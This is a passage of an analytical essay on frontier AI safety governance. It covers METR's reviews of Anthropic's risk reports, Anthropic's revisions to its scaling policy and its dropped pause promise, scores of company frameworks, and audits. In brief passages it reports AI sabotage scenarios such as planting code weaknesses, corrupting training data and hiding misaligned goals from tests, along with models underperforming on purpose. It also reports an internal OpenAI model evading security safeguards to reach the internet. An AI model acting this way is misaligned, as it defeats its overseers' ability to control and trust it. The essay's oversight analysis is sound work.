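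The survey was better suited to its original purpose, which was to help Anthropic decide whether the model had crossed a threshold in its safety framework. Knowing whether most staff think so is useful for that decision. The company also acted cautiously, publishing a report on sabotage risk as though the model might have crossed the threshold. But the Risk Report used the same answers to support a rating of "very low", which requires much stronger evidence than "probably not".

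### METR's ratings

METR judged each of the report's main claims on three criteria. *Adequacy of information* is whether the report explains its evidence clearly. *Analytical rigour* is whether the reasoning supports the claim and whether the report describes its strength realistically. *Agreement* is whether METR thinks the claim has strong support, in the report or elsewhere. Because the criteria are separate, a reviewer can agree with a claim but reject the report's argument for it.

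METR also graded its individual objections. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion, a significant issue creates real uncertainty about a claim but leaves the key conclusion standing, and a critical issue is likely to change that conclusion. These are the ratings in the updated version of the review:

| Anthropic's claim | Rigour | Information | METR's view |
|---|---|---|---|
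| Opus 4.6 is not at, or very close to, full automation of R&D in key fields | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not applicable | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from automated R&D is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
| It would also be very low if all developers had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Not applicable | Agree |
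| If Anthropic becomes less confident of the model's limits, its reports must become more comprehensive | Sufficient | Not applicable | Agree |

METR accepts that the model cannot fully automate R&D and that the risk is very low, but it is unsure whether the first implies the second, mainly because AI could speed up research enormously without fully automating it. If models did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analysed the results, while people only chose the overall direction, progress might still become dangerously fast. The formula above leaves out this possibility because it rests on the same assumption as Anthropic's argument, that there is no catastrophe without full automation.

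METR raised three more significant issues. It thought AI research would probably give early warning for other fields, but that Anthropic should argue for this, for example by comparing models' performance with that of human experts in each field. It objected to the 50% floor on the survey's answers. It also doubted that staff could judge the model well, because its own randomised trials with software developers had made it sceptical of people's estimates of how AI affects their work. It was especially sceptical of staff's judgements about what a model they had not used much could do with better tools.

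METR considered the small sample only a minor issue. If sixteen randomly chosen employees all say no, as many as 17% of all employees might still say yes, by the same reasoning that applies to 300 clean trials. Those who would say yes could well be the people who know the model best. Anthropic's earlier surveys had concentrated on heavy users, but this one deliberately included others. Anthropic reasonably explained that heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate, but it also conceded that people without much experience of a model find it hard to have an informed opinion.

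METR (2026) rated no issue in its review as critical, but says it would likely have disagreed with the report's conclusion based on the original report alone. It explains that if it had been forced to rely on Anthropic's evidence, it would probably have asked for much more information, and would have called some issues critical if the answers had not satisfied it.

### What the outside evidence added

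METR had run its own test of Opus 4.6, measuring how long a software task the model could complete. It also noted that the public had been using the model for months without any credible report that it had substantially automated a dangerous field of research. Anthropic's private answers, which included examples of the model's mistakes and an analysis of how staff used it, also helped, but METR still needed the outside evidence to conclude that the risk was very low.

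The months of public use are good evidence that Opus 4.6 cannot fully automate research. If it could run a research laboratory, some customer would probably have tried this, and others would have heard about it. Public use is weaker evidence about whether the model accelerates research, since a company whose research had doubled in speed might keep that to itself.

This evidence also came too late to inform the release decision, because nobody had months of public experience with the model when Anthropic released it. The company had its saturated tests, its staff's opinions and its own impressions, and its conclusion turned out to be right. A developer that reasons this way about increasingly capable models will keep being right until one of them crosses the threshold, and the survey might well give the same result for that model.

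METR completed two versions of its review on 27 April. In the original, it assessed the report as Anthropic had published it and rated the miscounted answer a significant issue with the information. In the updated version, METR expected Anthropic to make clear that one person had never directly answered and to say that the survey had asked about "modest" improvements to the model's tools, so it dropped the corresponding objections. The word "modest" matters because a model that would need major improvements to replace a researcher is further from the threshold than the survey's question implies, and readers can't infer anything about major improvements from a "no" based on modest ones. The corrections would make the description of the survey more accurate without making the survey better evidence.

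METR recommended ways to gather better evidence in future. A survey could offer an answer such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or let people enter any percentage. It could also use neutral wording, include more people, and report how long each had used the model. Anthropic could track measures that would change before full automation, such as how much computing power its researchers need to reach a given level of performance.

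### The reviews of the sabotage reports

Earlier reviews of other parts of Anthropic's case were more favourable. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed the pilot report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and its March 2026 successor assessed the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

In its March *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR used the same three dimensions and again agreed with the overall conclusion. Anthropic had described eight ways a model might cause serious harm by sabotage, including planting hidden weaknesses in code and corrupting the training data of later models. METR agreed or mostly agreed that each contributed little risk, and found the reasoning sufficient for five. It was uncertain about one of the four general claims behind the argument, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from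 Anthropic's tests.

METR had already criticised the staff survey in this review. It did not think a small survey would reliably catch dangerous new abilities, and it complained of a lack of falsifiable predictions about which long tasks the model could complete. This weakness did less damage to the sabotage argument, because even if the model was more capable than staff believed, Anthropic could still point to its tests of the model's behaviour, its monitoring, and the difficulty of each route to disaster. The argument about automated R&D depended only on the model's limits, so doubts about the survey affected all of it.

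Both conclusions depended partly on events after release. METR said its confidence about sabotage, too, came partly from Opus 4.6 having been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

### The August 2026 report

In its next Risk Report, Anthropic rated the danger from automated R&D "low" instead of "very low". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code the company added to its products and internal systems. Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

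The argument had also changed. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) describes a new test, CoBench, which measures how often a model can find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its whole research staff would score about 85%. Its best internal model, known only as Model 2, scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for the earlier Mythos Preview.

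This is a clear improvement on the survey, because Anthropic has stated a result that would count against its claim. But the 85% level is the company's own judgement, and finding the cause of a known problem is a different skill from choosing what to research. Anthropic also left out the problems that Mythos Preview could solve reliably. This makes the test better at distinguishing new models, but Model 2's score of 62.8% therefore understates the share of all such problems it could solve.

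Two other changes deal with METR's objections, though its review may not have prompted them. Anthropic now treats a doubling of the pace of AI progress due to automation as a threshold and an early warning, so its argument no longer considers only full automation. It also looked directly at other fields, including robotics, biotechnology, energy and weapons development, but the evidence on these is thin. The evidence for robotics was one interviewee's estimate that AI had sped up research by 10%.

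The comparison with entry-level researchers had become much less reassuring. As thezvi reads the August report, substantial numbers of engineers were beginning to say that models could potentially replace junior employees within several months. Anthropic now based its case on the claim that AI could not replace its entire research staff, "especially senior researchers". Between the two reports, the model's abilities had moved closer to the old threshold, and Anthropic's argument had come to depend on a higher one.

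Outsiders were also less able to check the conclusion. Anthropic planned to keep Model 2 for internal use, so they would not have months of public use to make up for weak evidence in the report. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, had the power to request an external review of the report but had not done so.

A review like METR's would not have caught the gap in Anthropic's classifiers that led the company to revise its February rating for known chemical and biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that roughly 50,000 people had unfiltered access. METR had not reviewed the chapter on these weapons, but a reviewer who did would have found only a description of filters that screened requests as they arrived.

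### Developers that publish less

Anthropic's defenders can fairly object that the company drew this criticism because it was open. It published the survey's size and question and, in the system card, the awkward first answers. If a developer had written only "our experts consider the risk very low", METR would have had nothing to find fault with. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, published in February before METR's review, thezvi responded to Anthropic's reliance on a staff survey with "Yikes", but added that every other developer's system was worse.

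The public details revealed the main weakness, that the case depended on the opinions of sixteen employees about a 50% threshold, but not its full extent. METR needed the confidential questions to discover the survey's title and lowest answer, and it learned of the missing answer only because Anthropic told it. Anthropic deserves credit for that disclosure, which let METR correct a sentence that the public could not have known was wrong.

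Other developers have had a different kind of outside scrutiny. The nearest comparison is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR tested the companies' internal models and considered whether AI agents had the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm inside the companies that made them. METR assessed the risk itself rather than rating each claim in a company's published argument. METR (2026) notes in a progress report that it also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release, but a test of a model's abilities does not show whether its developer reasoned well about them.

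The objection is therefore right about how to compare developers, though it doesn't make the survey stronger evidence. The remedy is to put the same questions to companies that publish less. If a company said only that the risk is very low, a reviewer would have almost no information to assess and no reasoning to check for rigour, and could agree only as far as outside evidence allowed. Someone who counted the published criticisms of each company would rank that company above Anthropic.

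## When a safety framework commits a company to anything

METR could check Anthropic's reasoning about Opus 4.6 against a model that already existed. Anyone who worries about the next model needs to know what its developer will do if the model turns out to be dangerous, but has little evidence except the developer's promises. Companies put most of these promises in their safety frameworks, which mix firm promises with plans, hopes and advice to others.

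### Commitments, intentions, goals and recommendations

A company that makes a *commitment* rules out some future conduct of its own, so it could break its word by something it does or fails to do. A *statement of intent* only reports a present plan, so a later change of mind doesn't make it false. A *goal* is a result the company will try to reach, and the company breaks no promise if it tries and fails. In a *recommendation*, a company describes what developers in general should do, without promising to do it.

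Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, contains commitments, intentions, goals and forecasts. Anthropic makes a commitment when it writes, "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months." It states an intention when it writes that it "will work toward" regular outside review of those reports. It keeps its goals in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap and calls them "not hard commitments". It also recommends that any developer whose models could help novices make known chemical or biological weapons "should make a strong argument" that a catastrophe involving such weapons will not become significantly more likely. Anthropic expects to meet this standard itself but says it "cannot make guarantees", so this is a forecast, and Anthropic would not be breaking a commitment if it fell short.

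The word "will" in a safety framework is not a reliable sign of a commitment. A company that says it "will strive" or "will make a significant effort" to do something breaks its word only if it doesn't try, and outsiders can rarely see whether it tried.

### The parts of a checkable commitment

A promise such as "We will act if our model becomes too dangerous" can be checked only if the company states what triggers it, who decides that the trigger has been met, what the company must then do and by when, what exceptions apply, and how the company may change the promise.

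A full version might read: "If our model solves more than 20 of the 50 tasks in a named hacking test, as scored by an outside laboratory, we will withdraw it from sale within seven days and keep it off sale until the laboratory confirms that new safeguards have brought the score below ten. We will make an exception only if a court orders one. We will give six months' notice before weakening this promise." If the company leaves out any part, it can keep the model on sale without breaking its word:

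| Part left out | What the company can do |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Say that the model is powerful but not yet "too dangerous" |
| Who decides | Have its own staff rescore the test and find only 19 solutions |
| Required action | Add a warning to its website |
| Deadline | Still be "preparing the withdrawal" a year later |
| Limits on exceptions | Decide that a rival's similar model makes this a special case |
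| Rule for changes | Delete the promise the night before the laboratory reports |

The same point in symbols is:

breach = T and not A and not X and not R

A company breaches a safety commitment only if the trigger has been met, the company did not act before the deadline, no exception applies, and the company has not already revised the promise. A company that controls any one of these conditions can always avoid a breach. Whoever decides whether the trigger has been met controls the first condition. Without a deadline, nobody can ever establish that the company failed to act, because it may still do so.

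A promise can have every part and still be a bad one. Twenty tasks may be far too many, or the test may measure the wrong skill. But outsiders can at least argue about those choices before the model exists.

### What Anthropic promises now

Anthropic's most complete commitments concern procedure. It promises to publish risk reports on a schedule, to show the unredacted versions to at least 200 employees, and to commission an outside review, about once a year, of whether it followed its main procedures. Anyone can check whether the reports appear on schedule. But Anthropic says the annual review will cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", and a company could follow every procedure and still release a dangerous model.

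Anthropic's firmest promise about safeguards is that it "will maintain or improve on" its existing protections against known chemical and biological weapons. These include classifiers at least as robust as the first ones it built for the purpose. The promise has a baseline and no end date, but outsiders can't easily tell whether the company is keeping it. They had no way to discover the eleven-month gap in its classifiers until Anthropic disclosed it.

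For the other safeguards described in a risk report, Anthropic promises to keep its practices in line with the description *or* to "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations". It can therefore weaken a safeguard without breaking this promise, as long as it reports the change. The promise is effectively a commitment to disclose, which is still useful because readers would otherwise have to assume that an old description was still accurate.

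The policy's most demanding provisions apply to a "highly capable" model, and Anthropic has tried hard to define the trigger. It is met if models can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation. Doubling means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the efficiency, multiplying effective scale by 9, so a year at double speed would multiply it by 9 × 9, or 81. Progress must be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI.

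Even so, Anthropic decides whether the trigger has been met, which matters when the evidence is ambiguous. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), METR estimated that autumn that Anthropic was improving its models at "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the acceleration to AI itself. This resembles the trigger, but well-specified tasks are only some of what models do, and the policy does not use the previous year as its baseline. A reasonable person could argue either way.

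If Anthropic decides that a model has met the trigger, it must carry out security projects, keep and analyse logs of all its critical development work, assess its models' behaviour, and publish the results with an outside review. It does not have to stop, and it promises to delay development or release only in certain situations, which depend on its competitors. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, decide whether to go ahead. They need explicit approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only when comparisons with other developers' risks play a major role in the decision.

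### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic lists these promises in an appendix. For a highly capable model, they amount to the following:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
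| It has "strong evidence" that all competitors with such models can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay as needed until it does |
| At least one close competitor has weak safeguards, or the evidence is unclear | No delay, though it "would strongly consider pausing" |

The last row is not in the appendix, but it follows from the other two. It is probably the most dangerous of the three situations, and it is the one Anthropic thinks likely enough to prepare for. A single careless rival is enough to put Anthropic there, and so is a lack of information. The company concedes that it will often not know enough about its competitors to tell which situation it is in. In a safety case, doubt counts against release because the developer bears the burden of proof, whereas here Anthropic is freed from its promise to delay if it is in doubt about its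 competitors.

Anthropic makes one more promise of this type, for all its models. It "will make a significant effort" to match any much better safeguard that a competitor adopts and Anthropic could copy at similar cost, but it "will not necessarily delay" anything in the meantime.

Companies can all keep promises like these without doing anything. Suppose two companies each promise to add an expensive safeguard if the other does. Both keep their word if both add it, or if neither does. The outcome depends on where they start. Two companies that already have the safeguard will keep it if each promises to use it unless the other abandons it, but two companies without it will both wait if each promises to adopt it once the other has it.

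Anthropic moved roughly from the first rule to the second in February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, explains that the company used to start from strong safeguards and reserve the right to lower them if competitors had weaker ones. Now it starts from weaker safeguards and promises stronger ones if competitors adopt them or if it has a clear lead.

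A good argument for such conditions is that if a careful developer stops and a careless one doesn't, the careless one may build the most powerful model. A conditional promise is also easier to keep, which makes it easier to believe. But the new policy is hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, in which Anthropic promised to hold back a model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds, with no exception for what competitors did.

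### Twelve frameworks scored

In *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Lily Stelling and five colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that rates developers' risk management, scored the promises of twelve companies against 65 criteria. They drew the criteria from established practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, and grouped them under four equally weighted headings. They gave each company a score from 0% to 100% on each criterion, with a supporting quotation and their reasons. Firm promises scored higher than phrases like "we may consider". Two researchers did the scoring, and two others checked it for consistency.

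Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on each criterion would score 54%.

| Company | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
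| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best practices combined | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

The 54% undermines the excuse that better promises are impossible, since at least one company had already made each of them. It doesn't prove that one company could manage them all at once. The largest gap is in governance, where companies could adopt practices from other industries without any new science. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

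Many of the low marks came from incomplete commitments. All twelve companies scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would tolerate, and they often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Stelling and colleagues also found that it was often unclear who made the final decision or had a veto, and that several companies measured risk relative to competitors. If each company may relax its standards when another does, standards can fall across the industry without any company breaking its commitments.

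OpenAI's promise not to deploy a model that gives novices meaningful help with biological or chemical weapons has a fairly clear trigger and a clear action. The promise is vague about when the restriction ends, because two honest people could disagree about whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

Google DeepMind lost marks for phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". That wording doesn't oblige anyone to make an update or specify who decides whether one is necessary. Meta scored slightly higher, partly because it promised more explicitly to work out how its models could lead to each kind of catastrophe, and gave more detail on how it would monitor them after release. One of its scenarios is a model that can break into a company-sized network from start to finish without human help, even though the network has up-to-date software and requires more than a password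 to log in. A tester could check for this ability by building such a network and having the model attack it.

The weak part of xAI's framework was its rule for changes. The company put specific capability thresholds in a draft and removed them from the final version of August 2025. Its Grok 4 model exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. Stelling and her colleagues do not establish why xAI removed the thresholds, but without them, Grok 4's score could no longer put the company in breach of its framework. xAI also released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had promised in the framework to share its test results.

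The scores have serious limits, most of which the researchers state. They assessed only what companies promised in their frameworks, not whether the promises were wise or kept. A company can gain marks for setting a threshold that is much too high or for making promises it does not mean to keep, while a careful company that writes little will score badly. The benchmark is an ideal that the researchers did not expect any company to meet.

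Scoring also involves judgement. In the middle of the scale, grades are 25 points apart, so a one-grade change on a criterion of average weight moves the overall score by about 0.4 points. Three such changes could reverse the order of Anthropic and OpenAI. Other raters rank companies differently because they measure other things. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, and the Future of Life Institute's index, which also covers research and other conduct, put Google DeepMind ahead of Meta too. SaferAI discloses that it has a conflict of interest because it helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%.

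Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025. The researchers had finished before the company replaced it.

### How Anthropic's promise to pause ended

Anthropic published the first version of its safety policy in September 2023. It defined levels of capability and the safeguards each would require, and said the company would pause if it reached a level before the safeguards were ready. Williams and Freund quote the company calling the policy a "public commitment" to hold back any model that could cause a catastrophe until adequate protection was in place.

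The promise always had an exception, at first only for an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor whose recklessness was about to cause a global catastrophe. In the second version, from October 2024, Anthropic widened the exception considerably. It might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed or was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. If it did so, it would invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

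Anthropic changed other parts of the policy too. In October 2024 it replaced tests specified in advance with a general duty to show that its models were far enough below the thresholds, and it extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each level before reaching the one below. In May 2025 it narrowed the security standard for its third level, ASL-3, so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. The company explained that the threats in question did not depend much on such theft, which may be right, but it changed what counted as meeting the standard in the same month that it put the ASL-3 protections into force.

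By early 2026, Anthropic's models were close to another threshold, the ability to do the work of an entry-level researcher. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels. On 10 February, Anthropic announced that Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but said that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later it published version 3.0 of its framework, which no longer contained the threshold or the duty. In the meantime, it had published a sabotage report on Opus 4.6 despite its finding that the model did not cross the threshold, so version 3.0 removed a duty that Anthropic was largely fulfilling anyway.

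Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) divided the company's old commitments into plans it expected to carry out whatever others did and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. The recommendations include security good enough to stop well-resourced states from stealing a model, and Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." The new version dropped the promise to pause, except in the competitor scenarios, but Anthropic kept all the safeguards it already had.

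Anthropic amended the new policy four times in the next four and a half months. In April it clarified that it could still pause when the policy did not require it to, and then gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In May it rewrote the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. Version 3.0 had covered models that could "significantly help" a capable team to make weapons far more destructive than the Covid-19 pandemic. The threshold is now harder to reach in one respect, because a model must be able to replace the world's scarce experts, and easier in another, because weapons comparable to the pandemic are enough. In the changelog, Anthropic explains only that the new threshold will "better track the threat model of concern". In July it stopped promising to show unredacted risk reports to all staff with regular clearance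 and set the number at 200 instead, but promised to tell the public whenever it had redacted something.

### The case for version 3.0

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, and writes that a voluntary pause was never a core goal. He wanted companies to feel pressure to build safeguards, to try out practices that governments might later require, and to help people agree about the risks. He argues that once a company has publicly said what safety requires, it will be embarrassed to fall short, even if its promise is not ironclad.

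By Karnofsky's account, the policy worked for ASL-3. Anthropic made its models much harder to trick into helping with biological weapons than it would have otherwise. The policy made a difference because the work needed cooperation from many teams with other priorities. It did not work for the next levels, which seemed to require protecting models from theft by states. The company's leaders thought it reasonably likely that they would need this protection within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to achieve it in that time without pausing, possibly for years. Staff lost the urgency they had felt about ASL-3 because they could not reach the new target.

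He also describes a "grey zone" in which a company cannot show that a risk is low but also cannot convince others that it is high. Anthropic activated ASL-3 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that paused in the grey zone would probably fail to persuade governments to act, and might seem to be raising a false alarm.

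The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to deceive itself, because if admitting that a model had crossed a threshold meant stopping work, staff would be tempted to find that it had not. This is the strongest argument for the change, since it applies to any promise whose maker also decides when it takes effect. But a company could address the problem by having someone else decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, whereas Anthropic kept that decision and removed most of the consequences.

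Competition was the other main reason. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

### The critics' case

Critics answered that people had relied on the promise. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Ulysses passing the Sirens. Another commenter said people had made career decisions because of it. They had expected the company to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but not to drop the promise to pause.

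Karnofsky accepts that people could easily get this impression and that Anthropic was responsible for it, but he was surprised by how few specifics he had seen about who had promised what to whom. The complaint is hard for outsiders to assess because many of the assurances Habryka describes were made in private conversations.

Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, insisted in 2023 that the conditions for a pause were very clear. After the change, he maintained that he had been right because the conditions were in the text, and that whether Anthropic might rewrite the text was a separate question. Habryka replied that the deciding condition was whether the company's leaders thought a pause was a good idea, because otherwise they would change the policy. Hubinger was right that the policy contained the trigger and the action (T and A in the formula above), but someone who wanted to know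 whether Anthropic would ever stop also needed to know about R, which was Habryka's point.

Some critics agreed that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it openly, but still thought the company should answer for having made the promise. These positions are compatible. Karnofsky gives good reasons why a rigid promise was a mistake, but those reasons don't show that other people were wrong to believe it.

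Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but came to view it more favourably. They reasoned that Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, kept it and used the exception when the time came, or dropped it and said why. They doubted that the company would ever have paused, and they thought using the exception would have tempted it to understate the risk it was adding. They preferred that it drop the promise openly. They also valued the new risk reports because no other company explained its decisions in such a structured way.

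Williams and Freund had several reservations. A company that breaks a promise to pause attracts far more attention than one that publishes a report admitting high risk and carries on. Other developers might copy the weaker promises without the extra disclosure. Anthropic would also still be assessing itself. They thought it could have promised more without waiting for anyone else, such as a minimum number of staff working on its safety goals, or a board vote before it released models above a certain capability.

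### Whether a revisable promise can be an assurance

Anthropic has always said that it might revise its policy. Under the current rule, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change and the board approves it "in consultation with" the trust, which has no veto. The company must publish the new version on or before the day it takes effect, so it could remove a promise and, on the same day, do what the promise had forbidden.

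A company in this position has three choices when a promise becomes inconvenient. It can keep the promise at a cost K, break it openly at a cost B, or revise it first at a cost C. If it considers only these costs, it will keep the promise as long as

K < B and K < C

Suppose a pause would cost a company $5 billion in lost sales, breaking its promise to pause would cost $10 billion in penalties and lost trust, and revising the promise would cost $1 billion in bad publicity. The company will revise the promise. Doubling the penalty for a breach would not change this, because the company avoids the penalty by revising. Laws that punish developers for violating their own frameworks have the same weakness if developers can rewrite the frameworks freely.

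A promise that a company can revise is an assurance only if keeping it would hurt the company less than revising it. Such a promise is still worth something, since Anthropic would look foolish if it abolished risk reports to avoid the expense of writing one. But a promise to halt the company's main business is the kind most likely to become more damaging to keep than to revise. Anthropic's revision drew criticism and lost it trust, though nine months later the company completed the largest stock market flotation on record.

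Companies could raise C and still be able to learn. They could give several months' notice of any change that weakens a promise, let an independent body veto it, or apply the weaker version only to models whose training has not begun. If Anthropic had given six months' notice, it could still have adopted version 3.0, but critics would have had time to respond first and the old promise would have covered Opus 4.6. Karnofsky's objection that the future is hard to predict is a reason not to make promises that can never change, but a much weaker reason not to delay changes.

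### Promises kept and delays nobody had promised

Companies keep some of their promises. When Anthropic released Opus 4.5, it promised to write sabotage reports on all clearly more capable frontier models, and it did so for Opus 4.6. Companies have also broken simple promises that anyone could check. Six of the companies that agreed in Seoul to publish a framework had not done so by the time of Stelling and her colleagues' assessment.

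One of Anthropic's goals, though not a commitment, was more definite than many companies' commitments. In February 2026 it set out to build an internal method for finding ways past its biological and chemical weapons classifiers. The method had to do at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme, who earn rewards for finding such flaws. The deadline was 1 January 2027, and the test was a report comparing the two sets of findings. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met the goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with bug bounties that it ran between April and September. Anthropic judged its own success, but an outsider with the two sets of findings could repeat the comparison, which no one could do for wording such as "sufficiently minimize".

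In November 2026, nine months after it dropped the promise to pause, Anthropic announced that it would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Its framework did not require the delay, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said no incident had prompted it. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes him as saying the company had separately paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough.

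In September, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

These delays support Karnofsky's view that a company can act cautiously without having committed to do so. They are also better evidence of a company's priorities than a promise, because delay is expensive when American developers are, as Amodei says, rarely more than a few months apart. It is unclear how much this delay cost Anthropic. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, although other news may have contributed.

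But outsiders could not have used the framework to predict the delay or insist on it, and they cannot tell when it should end. Amodei said that Anthropic would extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", without saying what would satisfy the company. He also announced an experimental 14-day wait between training a model that "advances the frontier" and using it for research to make later models more capable. The length of the wait is fixed, but Anthropic decides which models it applies to. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei wants the whole industry to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic's trial is less than a quarter of the shortest wait he wants.

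*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls such measures voluntary first steps "which we hope to formalize over time". Anthropic had already set a date for part of this work. *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company's October roadmap includes a policy on how fast AI development should go. If the policy states what would trigger a delay, who outside the company would confirm that the trigger had been met, and how much notice Anthropic would give before changing the rule, outsiders will be able to tell when the next delay is due.

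## Who checks the claim, and with what access

Even if Anthropic states what would trigger its next delay, someone will have to check whether the trigger has occurred, and most of the evidence will be inside the company.

Developers can't publish all the evidence behind a safety claim, because some of it would help attackers, and their logs contain the conversations of customers who never agreed to publication.

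Only an expert can judge much of the remaining evidence. Anthropic disclosed that Opus 4.6 scored 0.613 on a set of research problems, but few members of the public could tell whether the problems resembled real research or whether the testers had given the model suitable tools. Even experts can rarely tell from public documents whether a company softened or omitted its worst results.

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues expect confidential evidence to become more important. Developers may use some dangerous systems only internally, where the public can't test them, as Anthropic planned to do with Model 2. Developers also have more reason to keep quiet about their safeguards as criminals and states misuse AI. And if models learn to underperform on purpose, reviewers will need to examine how a model reached an answer as well as the answer itself.

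The researchers therefore propose audits, in which outside experts use non-public information to check a developer's claims and practices. Companies already show their secrets to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under strict terms. In a merger, for example, a "clean team" may read the other side's confidential figures as long as its members stay out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. An AI company could have auditors work in its offices, on its computers. The public would then have to trust the auditors instead of the company, which is an improvement only if the auditors are in a better position to tell the truth.

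### The parts of independence

A reviewer's independence depends on who chose it, who pays it, who decides what it examines, what it may see, and who can stop it from publishing. Being a separate organisation is not enough. QinetiQ was separate from BAE Systems, but it approved the Nimrod safety case without reading the company's reports.

A company that chooses its own reviewer can pick a lenient one, or replace a strict one the following year. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports Elon Musk's suggestion that leading developers, including several Chinese ones, test each other's models before release. Competitors would have the expertise and no reason to be lenient. But they would benefit from exaggerating any fault they found, and few companies would want to give them much access.

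Payment creates a similar problem. The AI Evaluator Forum's first standard for outside evaluations, AEF-1, rules out fees that depend on the result. A reviewer on a flat fee may still want next year's contract, so Brundage and colleagues want audit firms not to rely heavily on any one client. Other professions often limit each client to 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. Such a limit would be hard to meet in an industry with so few frontier developers. A firm whose only clients were six of them, all paying equal fees, would get 16.7% of its revenue from each.

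The scope of a review determines which faults the reviewer can find. A developer has many versions of its models, including research versions, copies for particular customers and internal tools with wide permissions. An auditor could establish that the main public product has good safeguards and miss a more dangerous system elsewhere in the company. The finding would be true, but readers might take it as a verdict on the whole company. Similarly, a security auditor could correctly find that a company protects its public website well but miss that the stored model weights are exposed.

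A reviewer's access limits what they can check. To learn the most a model could do if its safeguards failed, a reviewer needs a version without them. A reviewer checking whether the company follows its own procedures needs to read records of decisions and interview the staff who made them.

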